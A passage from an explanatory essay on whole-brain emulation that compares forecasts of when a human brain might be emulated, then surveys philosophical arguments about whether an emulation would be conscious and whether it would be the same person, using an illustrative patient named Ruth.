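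Dropping the condition can also reverse a comparison. The older-data variant's median is five years earlier than the main version's, but its overall probability of an emulation by 2064 is lower. Only 49% of its runs succeed, and three quarters of those have done so by 2074, so its probability by 2064 is below 0.37, compared with 0.40 for the main version. The main version reaches an overall probability of one half in roughly 2072, while the older-data variant never reaches it. With the 0.6 included, the main version never reaches it either, because its probability cannot rise above 0.48.

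The estimates so far concern only F, whether the model works. Ruth's case used invented credences of 0.6 that a working emulation is conscious and 0.4 that a conscious one is the original person. Multiplying the 0.24 probability of F by both gives a probability of about 0.06 that the emulation works, is conscious and is the original person. This calculation also assumes that the first emulation is of a particular person.

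### What 312 neuroscientists expect

The survey on memory storage by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also included questions about emulation. Between August and October 2024 they wrote to 305 authors working on the physical traces of memory, offering $75, and to 4,125 people listed in the programmes of a computational and systems neuroscience conference, offering $20. Of those whose addresses worked, 12.1% of the first group and 7.3% of the second replied, and about three quarters of those who replied finished all the required questions. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that the respondents were mainly emulation enthusiasts.

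The respondents did not agree on the critical scale, meaning how fine a scan must be to capture a memory. Most thought that the scan must show structures about 500 nanometres across and could ignore the atomic details of molecules. Opinion was divided between these limits, although a majority thought that a scan must record the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. This does not necessarily mean that an emulation needs finer detail than Sandberg's level 5, because a molecule can be scanned without being simulated. For example, a technician might count the receptors at a synapse only to set one number in the model, the strength of the synapse.

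The researchers also asked how likely it was that a brain preserved with chemicals and then stored at low temperature would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories, assuming the preservation had gone perfectly. The median answer was 41%, but few people gave an answer close to that. Answers clustered around 10% and around 75%. Expertise did not explain the split, because people who knew more about memory, preservation or neural modelling gave no reliably higher or lower answers. They also tended to think that their colleagues agreed with them.

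The researchers then asked how likely it is that an emulation reproducing the animal's memory-related behaviour could in theory be created. The median answer was 40% if modellers had only the preserved brain and general data on the species, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings of the same animal's brain cells. The 22-point gap suggests that many neuroscientists expect structure alone to leave out something important about an individual. Oddly, the 40% is almost the same as the answer for decoding a few memories, which should be much easier than emulating the whole brain. Respondents may not have distinguished the questions very finely, and some described their own answers as speculation in their comments.

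For dates, respondents chose the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents chose from a fixed list of dates that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so the dates for human emulation are coarse. The list also included "Never", so the figures already allow for that possibility and need no conversion. They are comparable to the model's probability of a human emulation by 2064, not to the 2064 median. The typical neuroscientist in this survey put that probability below 10%, compared with 40% in Sandberg's model, or 24% once the illustrative doubt about its assumptions is included.

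Neither source is clearly better. Sandberg states his assumptions, so readers can change them, but they come from one person. The survey collects many opinions but doesn't show how respondents reached them. Since experts on memory have no record of predicting engineering projects a century ahead, the survey is better evidence that neuroscientists see serious obstacles than that emulation will arrive in any particular year.

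### Why 22% agreement is not a 22% chance

A much larger survey seems at first to show that neuroscientists are more sceptical than this. For *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (2026), Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues wrote to 280,225 researchers in April and May 2025 and analysed answers from 2,657 of them. Only 21.85% agreed, partially or totally, that neuroscience will achieve "mental uploading", defined as transferring a human's mental activity to a synthetic device. The researchers compare this with the 62% from the earlier survey and call their own respondents more conservative.

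The 62% is the median of the probabilities that people gave, while the 21.85% is the share of people who agreed. If a hundred neuroscientists each thought uploading 40% likely, perhaps none would agree that it will happen. If 22 of them thought it 90% likely and the other 78 thought it 30% likely, 22% would agree, although the average probability would be 43%. Converting the share into a probability requires knowing how confident the people on each side are.

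The propositions also differ. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation by its internal causal structure and by behaviour indistinguishable from the original's, which is F. For the 62% figure, they also told people to assume that the scan and the recordings already existed. Navarro-Peña and colleagues asked whether neuroscience will in fact succeed, and whether mental activity will be *transferred*. Their statement combines F with C and, on a natural reading, with I. A neuroscientist who is certain that an emulation of Ruth would behave like Ruth, but doubts that it would have any experiences, can reasonably disagree with the statement. So can one who thinks that the emulation would be conscious but would be a copy, with nothing transferred.

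In the same survey, about 35% of respondents agreed that a human being is a set of functions that different physical materials could carry out, a view close to functionalism. So at least 13% accepted this view without agreeing that uploading will happen. Their doubts are presumably about the engineering, or what "transfer" means, rather than whether a mind could be made of other materials.

The survey's response rate was 1.39%, so the answers could easily be unrepresentative. The researchers suspect that it attracted people already interested in the mind–brain problem, and they found that the sample was skewed towards older men in Western countries. The sample's size makes the percentages precise for the people who answered, but it doesn't correct for differences between them and those who didn't.

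### Checking the 2014 guesses against 2026

Some of Sandberg's inputs can now be updated. He assumed that industrial-scale research on whole-brain scanning could start at any time between 2014 and 2044, which gave an average start of 2029. A project that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, according to Asimov Press. If one judges that industrial-scale work has still not begun, the remaining range is 2026 to 2044 and the average start moves to 2035, which delays scanning and neuroscience by about six years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

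Hardware looks more favourable. An emulation at levels 4 and 5 needs about 10^19 operations a second, far below the point where Sandberg's runs begin to fail. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one human emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 graphics processors, and that renting 20,000 of them costs about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year, which is within Sandberg's budget range. The memo's author made these rough estimates with help from an AI model. If they are approximately right, and levels 4 and 5 are detailed enough, hardware will probably not be the last requirement to be met, and each year of waiting for neuroscience adds to the overshoot.

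A 2024 simulation gives grounds for caution about these estimates. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They guessed most of the wiring from a coarse brain scan and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has. The simulation still ran 120 times slower than a brain, mainly because the processors were waiting for messages from one another. Sandberg had considered only calculation speed, and expected sufficient storage to be available many years before sufficient speed. Memory and the links between processors are now the tighter limits, and leaving them out is the kind of omission Alstott warned about.

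More recent forecasts vary as much as the older ones. In October 2025, the main question on Metaculus had a median of November 2073 from 173 forecasters. A related page, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), shows a range from January 2042 to 2207 around that date. In Asimov Press, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report on the field, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He assumes that an animal with fewer than a million neurons will be emulated first, and says that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic.

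| Forecast | Made | What the date refers to | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, main version | 2014 | Human emulation, if hardware is ever good enough | 2064 |
| Sandberg, older price data | 2014 | The same | 2059 |
| Sandberg, no price floor | 2014 | Human emulation | 2115 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Human emulation, with "never" as a possible answer | 2125 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | First full emulation of a human brain | 2073 |
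| Asimov Press | 2026 | Generic human emulation, if a small animal's works first | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

### How much faster AI progress should move the dates

Sandberg's model has no term for AI that speeds up research, and the neuroscientists gave their dates in 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than in 2026. Accounting for faster research would move the estimated dates earlier, but AI will not shorten every step equally.

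AI helps most with work done on a computer. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have mapped, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracings. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, according to the memo on the AI transition. Asimov Press reports that a newer tracing program from Google cuts this human work about 80-fold. That would still leave nearly four billion hours, or a year's work for about two million people, but better software could plausibly remove most of that too.

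Work on tissue is harder to speed up. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, or robots in their place. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but the chemical preparation takes several weeks regardless of funding. Neurons grown for experiments on learning need one to three months to mature. A careful team would also scan and emulate at least one whole mouse first, because scanning destroys the brain and missed measurements can't be taken later. The memo concludes that even after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work, a human emulation would take at least six months if everything went right, and more realistically over a year. Schons has similar doubts because dozens of steps depend on one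 another, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI will compress a century of progress in neuroscience into five to ten years. The median neuroscientist put human emulation about a century away, so at Amodei's rate it would arrive within ten years of powerful AI. But he thinks uploading will probably take longer, because of technical and social difficulties that he does not go into. Someone can therefore accept his forecast for neuroscience without applying it to every part of emulation.

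A forecaster can include AI by treating it as a second route to the same result:

T = min(T₀, A + D),

where T₀ is the date without powerful AI, A is the year such AI arrives, and D is the further time that emulation takes. Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.5 that A comes by 2040, and of 0.5 that D is then no more than ten years. This route alone gives a probability of 0.25 by 2050, whereas the median neuroscientist did not reach even 10% until 2075. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon should therefore put a good deal more weight on early dates than the survey does.

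D also depends on whether anybody still wants to pay for emulation. The memo predicts that AI will do most intellectual work far more cheaply than emulations could, which would remove one reason to build them. But if even a small part of the money now spent on AI went to brain scanning, D could be short.

Faster research does not make it more likely that a brain can be emulated. If no scan can capture what matters, powerful AI will only help researchers learn that sooner. In the example with a credence of 0.6 in the model's untested assumptions, AI could bring the dates forward by decades, but the probability of ever having an emulation would still be at most 0.6. Only results such as a faithful emulation of a worm or a fly, or repeated failures to produce one, would be a reason to change that credence.

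## Whether an emulation would be conscious

Suppose Ruth's emulation remembers the summer her brother asks about, learns as she did and passes every test of F. Whether it experiences anything (C given F) depends on which properties of a brain produce experience. The main candidates are the brain's organisation, its living material, and the physical pattern of cause and effect among its parts.

A faithful emulation is the strongest case for consciousness in a computer, because many common doubts about AI don't apply to it. A chatbot has learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and its inner workings need not resemble a brain's, whereas an emulation reproduces the brain's own steps. Some theories link consciousness to feedback between brain areas, the broadcasting of information across the brain or the brain's monitoring of its own states, and an emulation would have a counterpart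 of each. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant parts of the cortex would not be conscious. Anyone who disagrees must hold that consciousness depends on something besides organisation.

### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gave the best-known argument that organisation is enough for consciousness. By organisation he means a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs. His principle of organisational invariance holds that two systems have the same experiences if they share this organisation in enough detail to fix their behaviour and are in corresponding states. He thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

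"Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. With Ruth in place of Chalmers himself, the fading qualia argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of Ruth's brain, with the same organisation, has no experiences.
2. Gradual replacement with silicon chips could turn Ruth's brain into the duplicate, neuron by neuron, without changing her organisation or behaviour.
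3. Ruth is conscious at the start and not at the end, so her experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many.
4. A sudden loss is implausible. Swapping one neuron back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law of nature has such a jump.
5. Fading is implausible too. Halfway through, Ruth might watch a basketball game and see pale pink where she used to see bright red, while insisting and believing that the colours were vivid. She would be rational, attentive and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing.
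6. So the supposition is probably false, and the duplicate is conscious.

Chalmers does not call this a proof. He grants that an unconscious duplicate is conceivable and asks only whether the laws of nature allow one. He also denies that his argument repeats the old paradox in which removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. He accepts that experience could fade by degrees, but objects to what the halfway cases would be like. If researchers found that no chip could do a neuron's job, Ruth would lower F, but Chalmers's principle would still stand because it concerns only systems that share the same organisation.

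The fading argument leaves open whether the duplicate has the same experiences as Ruth. It might see blue where she sees red, in which case the halfway Ruth would make no gross mistakes. The dancing qualia argument addresses this possibility. In this thought experiment, the replacement happens in ten equal steps. Red and blue differ too much for every step to be unnoticeable, so at least two neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences. The later stage's extra silicon circuit is then installed in the earlier stage's head, beside the neurons it duplicates, with a switch between them. Each flick of the switch would make the apple on Ruth's desk look blue instead of red, or red again. But her organisation never changes, so she would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds it far easier to believe that the two circuits give the same experience. He once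 considered this the stronger argument, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading one.

Both arguments end with chips connected like neurons, whereas Ruth's emulation would be a program on an ordinary computer. To get from chips to a program, Chalmers imagines tiny people who each do one neuron's job. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does them all. A processor that updates billions of simulated neurons in turn works in much the same way. Someone could accept that the chips would be conscious and still deny that the program would be, but would then need to explain how experience disappears as the jobs are combined.

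### Where opponents resist

Most objections are to premise 5. According to Mogensen, Ned Block thinks that the halfway Ruth is malfunctioning, because her introspection is failing. Chalmers counts her as healthy because her organisation is unchanged, but this assumes that organisation settles the matter. Another objection is that people with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, while Ruth's is not.

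Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, raises a similar doubt about the switch. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals before and after the switch is flipped, introspection could plausibly miss a real change in experience. This weakens the dancing qualia argument for anyone who thinks introspection works by receiving signals from other parts of the brain. Chalmers can still answer that such a large unnoticed change would be very odd, which is all he claimed.

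Mogensen's own reply lets a biological theorist avoid both the sudden loss and the fading. Suppose Ruth's experience of the game is a certain pattern of activity across her brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays as strong, but it becomes less clear whether it still counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace bit by bit with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Likewise, it becomes indeterminate whether Ruth has her original vivid experience, but she never has a paler one. She is therefore never definitely conscious and also badly mistaken about what she experiences.

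This reply requires that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires a kind of holism, on which each part of an experience depends on the whole. Otherwise, if surgeons replaced only the neurons for vision, Ruth might go blind, still hear the crowd, and insist that she could see. Mogensen avoids this by holding that the remaining neurons cannot produce the experience of hearing the crowd by themselves. Someone who accepts both assumptions can reject Chalmers's argument without committing to anything very implausible, but they still need a separate reason to think that neurons are necessary for consciousness.

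### Searle on simulation and duplication

The philosopher John Searle offered such a reason. A program is a set of formal steps, and anything that goes through those steps is running it. One of his examples, which Chalmers quotes, is "a sequence of water-pipes". Searle thought that brains cause experience through their physical powers, much as stomachs digest food through theirs. A computer model of a stomach digests nothing, even if it tracks every enzyme, because duplicating digestion takes a device that acts on food. In Searle's view, duplicating experience likewise takes a device with the relevant powers of a brain. Even a perfect emulation would only simulate those powers, because its neurons are just numbers in a computer's memory.

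Some simulations duplicate what they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Functionalists and Searle disagree about whether experience is more like addition or more like a storm, so his analogy between simulated brains and simulated storms persuades only those who already lean towards his view. The strangeness of conscious water pipes is also weak evidence against functionalism because, as Chalmers points out, it seems equally strange that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and they do.

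Searle also considered gradual replacement, imagining a patient who wants to cry out that she is going blind but hears her own voice calmly describe a red object. She is right about her experience but has lost control of what she says. Chalmers answers that nothing in her brain could produce these horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when she was enjoying the game, and Searle would hardly attribute the panic to the chips. Chalmers seems right about this, and Mogensen's reply is better than Searle's case because it does not need beliefs that make no difference to how the brain works.

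### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a more precise reason to deny that Ruth's emulation is conscious. It identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. The quantity Φ (phi) measures how far the system works as a whole. In simplified form,

Φ = the minimum, over all cuts, of D(intact system, cut system).

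A cut removes the influence of one part of the system on another. D is how much the cut changes what the system's present state determines about its own past and future. In a feed-forward network, signals never loop back, so later parts don't influence earlier ones. A cut in that direction therefore changes nothing, and Φ is zero. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that, as a consequence, an unconscious system could behave just like a conscious one, since feed-forward networks can produce any input-output behaviour.

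Applying the theory to Ruth's emulation means analysing the computer's transistors, not the neurons they simulate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that IIT concerns what a physical system can do to itself, so simulating the brain's feedback on a serial computer does not reproduce its causes and effects. Tononi and Christof Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), observe that each element of a digital circuit connects to only a few others. They suspect that the computer would therefore break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, none of which would have anything like Ruth's experience. They compare this to simulating a giant star, which does not bend space around the computer.

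Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, calculated exactly what integrated information theory (IIT) implies for small networks of simple on-off units, including a basic computer that simulated another network perfectly. The two did the same thing but differed in the experience that IIT assigns them, regardless of what the simulated network did. The researchers suggest more tentatively that a computer might even simulate all the neurons in a human brain without reproducing the person's experience.

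IIT does not require a conscious system to be biological. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain could be conscious in the way people are if its physical causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's. Ruth's emulation might therefore be conscious on a machine with a physical part for each neuron and connection but have almost no consciousness on rented graphics processors, even though it would say it was fine on both.

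Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to argue against IIT's conclusion about brain simulations. Supporters of IIT can reply that they never expected experience to follow behaviour, but this makes the theory hard to test. Researchers learn about consciousness largely from what people report, and under IIT a feed-forward system could give all the same reports without experiencing anything. Critics call this the unfolding argument, because it unfolds a network's loops into a feed-forward chain. They conclude that no experiment on behaviour could show whether IIT is right about such a system. The same would be true of IIT's conclusion about Ruth's emulation.

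### Seth's biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. He argues instead that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not think that life must be carbon-based, and he does not rule out building a conscious artefact.

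Seth points out that brains may do things that digital computers can only approximate. Electromagnetic fields vary continuously, neurotransmitters diffuse freely, and the exact timing of events may matter, whereas a computation in Turing's sense depends only on the order of its steps. Other biological functions, such as metabolism, need particular materials. But if the errors in an approximation stay below the brain's own noise, the emulation can still pass every test of F. Seth's examples then count against C given F only if experience depends on details that hardly affect behaviour, and he has shown that this is possible but not that it is likely.

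His positive case, quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, is that emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive come from the predictions a brain makes in regulating the body. In a living brain, the cells that make these predictions must also keep themselves alive. An emulated Ruth could have a virtual heart and virtual hunger, but her processors would not maintain themselves as cells do. If feeling depends on that self-maintenance, even a perfect model of the brain's signals would not feel anything.

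Seth's account of prediction helps explain why so much human feeling concerns the body. It is weaker evidence that only living things can feel, because a functionalist can accept all of it and point out that an emulation would make the same predictions. Seth expects artificial consciousness to become more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more life-like. An emulation on an ordinary computer would be very brain-like in its organisation but hardly life-like.

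### What the emulation could tell us

Given F, Ruth's emulation will say that it is conscious whether or not it is, so its report is very weak evidence about C. The same is true of years of heartfelt conversation, although they could reassure someone who still doubted F.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* argues from the cause of the report instead. Suppose engineers copy only how synapses behave, without trying to produce talk about experience. If the emulation talks about experience anyway, its talk almost certainly has the same kind of cause as ours. This is a good argument against the worry that the emulation is only a mimic. But a biological theorist can reply that in Ruth, neural activity both is the experience and causes the words, while in the emulation something else causes the words without being an experience. The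 argument therefore supports C mainly for people who already think that playing the same causal role is enough for consciousness.

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a chip test, which uses a person's own experience to check whether silicon can support consciousness. Doctors temporarily suppress a small region of the person's brain and let a silicon chip take over its work. The person then considers whether any part of their experience is missing. If nothing is, the doctors move on to the next region. The chips pass if they can replace the whole brain without the person noticing any loss. One failure proves little, because the doctors may have connected the chip badly, but repeated failures would suggest a problem with silicon itself.

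In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) object that the test has an "audience problem". It is meant to reassure people who would not trust a fully silicon person's claim to be conscious, but those people should also distrust the same claim from someone who is 90% silicon. Udell and Schwitzgebel imagine that part of the brain introspects by sending queries to other regions, one of which normally produces the feeling of thirst. If a chip replaces that region and sends back the usual signal, the person will sincerely report feeling thirsty, whether or not they feel anything. People who would trust that report mostly don't need the test.

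The objection is convincing, and Chalmers had already predicted that after such an experiment he would report no change, become even more convinced of his view, and still lack proof. A chip that does everything the original region did must lead to the same report. If the patient notices something missing, the chip has failed to reproduce some function. The chip test is therefore a sensitive test of F for partial replacements. Udell and Schwitzgebel think it is useful here because a gradual procedure might reveal differences in internal organisation that would not show up in a conversation with a finished emulation.

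### Putting a number on it

Someone who is unsure which theory is right can still form a credence in C given F. They multiply the credence in each group of theories by how likely those theories make it that the emulation is conscious, and add the results. As an illustration, take 0.6 for functionalist views, 0.3 for views on which the physical substrate matters, and 0.1 for everything else:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.635.

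The functionalist figure is 0.95 rather than 1 because experience might depend on some detail the emulation lacks. The 0.05 allows for substrate-dependent views on which the emulation might still be conscious. The last group includes theories that nobody has thought of yet, so its 0.5 expresses ignorance. All three weights assume F, so any theory that predicts F is false should get less weight here.

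| Functionalist | Substrate-dependent | Other | C given F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.815 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.635 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.365 |

Moving 0.1 of weight from functionalist to substrate-dependent views lowers the total by 0.09. The guess about unknown theories matters much less. Changing it from 0.5 to 0 or 1 in the original example gives a total of 0.585 or 0.685. Hardware can matter about as much as moving 0.1 of weight between views. Suppose IIT accounts for 0.1 of the substrate-dependent weight, and the emulation runs on a machine with a physical part for each neuron, so that the probability of consciousness under IIT is 0.9 instead of 0.05. The total then rises from 0.635 to 0.72, even though the program is the same.

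Surveys are a poor source for the weights because they mainly show that experts disagree. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey in which 25% of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. These answers combine views about consciousness with guesses about technology, and they are not specifically about emulations. In the survey by Navarro-Peña and colleagues, 34.69% of neuroscientists agreed with functionalism, but respondents could also agree with its rivals, and agreement with the five positions adds up to 219%. Navarro-Peña and colleagues also mention a survey of 232 consciousness researchers, but it did not cover the relation between mind and body. Even a perfect poll would be weak evidence about which theory is true, because no expert has ever been able to check a judgment about whether a machine is conscious and learn from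 the mistake. The disagreement does mean that a credence very close to 0 or 1 needs an unusually good argument.

A weather forecaster can check her 60% forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days. Nobody can do this for emulations, so the third decimal of 0.635 means nothing, and "somewhere between 0.35 and 0.8" is a more honest summary of the table. The calculation is still useful for catching inconsistencies. Somebody who gives substrate-dependent views a weight of 0.3 and accepts the 0.05 cannot be more than 0.715 confident that Ruth's emulation is conscious, even if every other theory guarantees it. The calculation also helps prevent double counting. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* describes a reviewer's hope that the article would shift his credences substantially. It did not, partly because he had already taken some of its points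 into account. The case for precaution starts from the fact that none of the totals in the table, though they vary widely, is low enough to treat an emulation's pain as impossible.

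## Whether an emulation would be the same person

Suppose Ruth's emulation works and is conscious, so F and C are both true. Someone wakes in the virtual room, remembers Ruth's life and asks about Ruth's daughter. The remaining question, I, is whether this is Ruth or a new person who resembles her.

"The same" has two meanings here. Two copies of a novel are the same in that they are exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. Ruth at seven and Ruth at forty are very different but are one person, which is numerical identity. This section concerns the second meaning. With numerical identity, if A is B and B is C, then A is C. So if technicians start two emulations from one scan of Ruth and each of them is Ruth, the two must be one person. But they are plainly two, since one can laugh while the other cries.

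### Seven views and four cases

Animalists hold that Ruth is a human organism and exists as long as its biological life continues. Bamford and Danaher (2017) point out in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* that such theories seem strongly opposed to uploading. On other bodily views, Ruth's body or brain has to continue, but it might not need to stay biological.

Many philosophers think instead that a person persists through psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link Ruth today with Ruth last year. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that this view favours uploading because the emulation's mental properties would resemble Ruth's and be caused by them, much as her mental properties today resemble and are caused by yesterday's. To avoid the contradiction about two emulations, defenders of the view usually add a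 no-branching clause, which says that continuity amounts to identity only when there is a single successor.

Robert Nozick proposed that Ruth is whoever continues her most closely, provided that the resemblance is close enough and no one else continues her equally closely. David Lewis thought of a person as a chain of momentary stages, and allowed two people to share stages as two roads can share a stretch. On his view, if Ruth is going to branch, there were two people all along. Michael Cerullo rejects the rule against branching and holds that one person can continue as two. Richard Swinburne and others believe that identity is a further fact beyond all bodily and psychological facts, such as having the same soul.

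The table shows whether Ruth survives in each case.

| View | Destructive scan, one emulation | Scan that spares the brain | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan, two emulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | No | As the woman in the hospital | Perhaps, while her living body lasts | No |
| Other bodily views | No | As the woman in the hospital | Yes, if a brain can acquire all new parts | No |
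| Psychological continuity, no branching | Yes | Strictly, no | Yes | No |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Yes, if close enough | As the woman in the hospital | Yes | No, because of the tie |
| Overlapping persons (Lewis) | Yes | Two people survive | Yes | Two people survive |
| Branching identity (Cerullo) | Yes | As both | Yes | As both |
| Further fact | Unknown | Presumably as the woman in the hospital | Unknown | Unknown, but as one at most |

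Two of these results are hard to accept. A strict no-branching clause implies that the woman who walks out of the hospital is not Ruth, merely because somebody has started running the emulation on a computer in another building. A defender can avoid this by requiring that continuity have its normal cause, a living brain, but then Ruth doesn't survive a destructive scan. Nozick's theory gives the natural answer that the woman in the hospital is Ruth, but it also implies that the emulation is Ruth if the technicians destroy her brain and somebody else if they spare it, although the emulation itself is the same in both cases.

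### Parfit's argument from fission

Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, argued that these puzzles matter less than they seem to, because identity is not what we should care about in survival. His main case is surgical. People can live on after surgeons remove one hemisphere of the brain, and Parfit supposes that each half could carry the whole of somebody's psychology. With Ruth as the patient, the argument runs:

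1. Surgeons destroy one half of Ruth's brain and transplant the other into a new body. The woman who wakes has Ruth's memories and character, and Ruth has survived.
2. Now suppose the surgeons transplant both halves, into two bodies. Each woman who wakes stands in the same relation to Ruth as the single survivor did.
3. Ruth cannot be both women, because they are two people, and nothing makes her one of them rather than the other. So she is neither.
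4. But her relation to each woman contains everything that made the first operation a success. A second success cannot add up to a failure.
5. So Ruth has lost identity and kept what matters. What matters must be something other than identity.

Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called Relation R, and that any reliable cause of it would do. If he is right, and a destructive scan followed by one emulation gives Ruth what matters, then starting a second emulation doesn't take that away. A second instance might still be bad for her in other ways, since the two would have only one daughter and one job between them, but that is hardly a reason to fear being copied as one fears death.

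Lewis's reply, the most important one, denies step 3. He holds that two people shared Ruth's body before the operation and that both survive it, so identity and Relation R always coincide. Parfit answered with a case in which one branch is short. Suppose a technician deletes one of the two emulations after an hour and the other runs for decades. On Lewis's view, one of the two people who shared Ruth's life dies within the hour. But before the scan there was only one train of thought, with a single wish to survive, which the long-lived emulation seems to satisfy. Lewis responded that the shared wish is "let us survive", in the weak sense that at least one of us should. This reply is consistent, but it concedes much of Parfit's point, because the survival of one person now satisfies the wish of another who has only an hour to live.

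Mark Johnston argued instead that even if Ruth should perhaps extend her concern to both successors in so strange a case, it doesn't follow that identity is unimportant in ordinary life, where nobody divides. This is a reasonable defence of everyday attitudes, but it would be less useful for emulations. Anyone who held an emulation's file could copy it, so division would become common.

### Branching identity

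According to Cerullo's theory of continuity of consciousness, a later conscious being continues an earlier one if it contains at least half of the earlier one's psychological structure. He bases this threshold on patients who live with a single hemisphere. His evidence that consciousness can branch comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons cut most of the connections between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In tests, each hemisphere can seem to have its own mind, and Cerullo concludes that both continue the original person. But researchers still disagree about whether these patients have one stream of consciousness or two, so the evidence is weaker than he suggests.

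Cerullo also adapts the fading qualia argument. Suppose Ruth dies and a new person begins at some point while chips take over from her neurons. Engineers could then run the replacement forwards and backwards, with each pass lasting 30 milliseconds, less than the shortest moment anyone can notice. New people would come into existence in the middle of a thought. Cerullo thinks that each would realise she had not lived through the last few seconds, yet could not say so or act on it, because the brain's organisation never changes. He considers this absurd. But she probably would not realise this, because she would have her predecessor's memories of those seconds and take them for her own. She would be right about everything she was experiencing and wrong only about whose past she remembered. That is odd, but less odd than fading qualia, where Chalmers's halfway Ruth was wrong about the colours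 in front of her.

Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, defends branching against the common objection that after a scan that spares the brain, "you" would still be looking out of your old eyes, so the upload is just a copy. He replies that this use of "you" assumes that only the person with the original brain is you. The woman in the hospital will feel that the procedure failed and the emulation will feel that it worked, but both have an equally smooth stream of thought leading back to Ruth. He also argues that survival doesn't need an unbroken stream, since nobody thinks that patients who are chilled for surgery until their brain activity stops are replicas when they wake.

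The charge of circularity is fair. The hypothermia patients show that a person can survive a pause in brain activity, which answers one common objection to scanning a preserved brain. But they are not evidence against a bodily view of identity, because each patient woke with the same brain.

Wiley accepts that his relation is not identity in the mathematical sense. It holds only backwards in time, so each successor can truly say "I was Ruth" although they are not each other, and he thinks the question of which one Ruth will become is badly formed. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes branching identity look very like Relation R under a more familiar name. It also gives little help to Ruth, who has to sign a consent form before either successor exists. Deciding what she should expect to experience raises a further problem about copying and probability.

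### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Chalmers is more confident that he would survive gradual replacement than a destructive scan. He imagines engineers replacing one per cent of a brain each month. After a hundred months no biological neurons are left, but it is hard to believe that the person dies in any particular month. The person could also stay conscious throughout.

Wiley and Koene argue that either both procedures preserve the person's identity or neither does. They assume that both work perfectly and produce the same physical object, so the scan leads to an artificial brain rather than a program. They then link the two through an intermediate case, in which tiny devices learn to imitate all of Ruth's neurons and then take over from them at the same instant.

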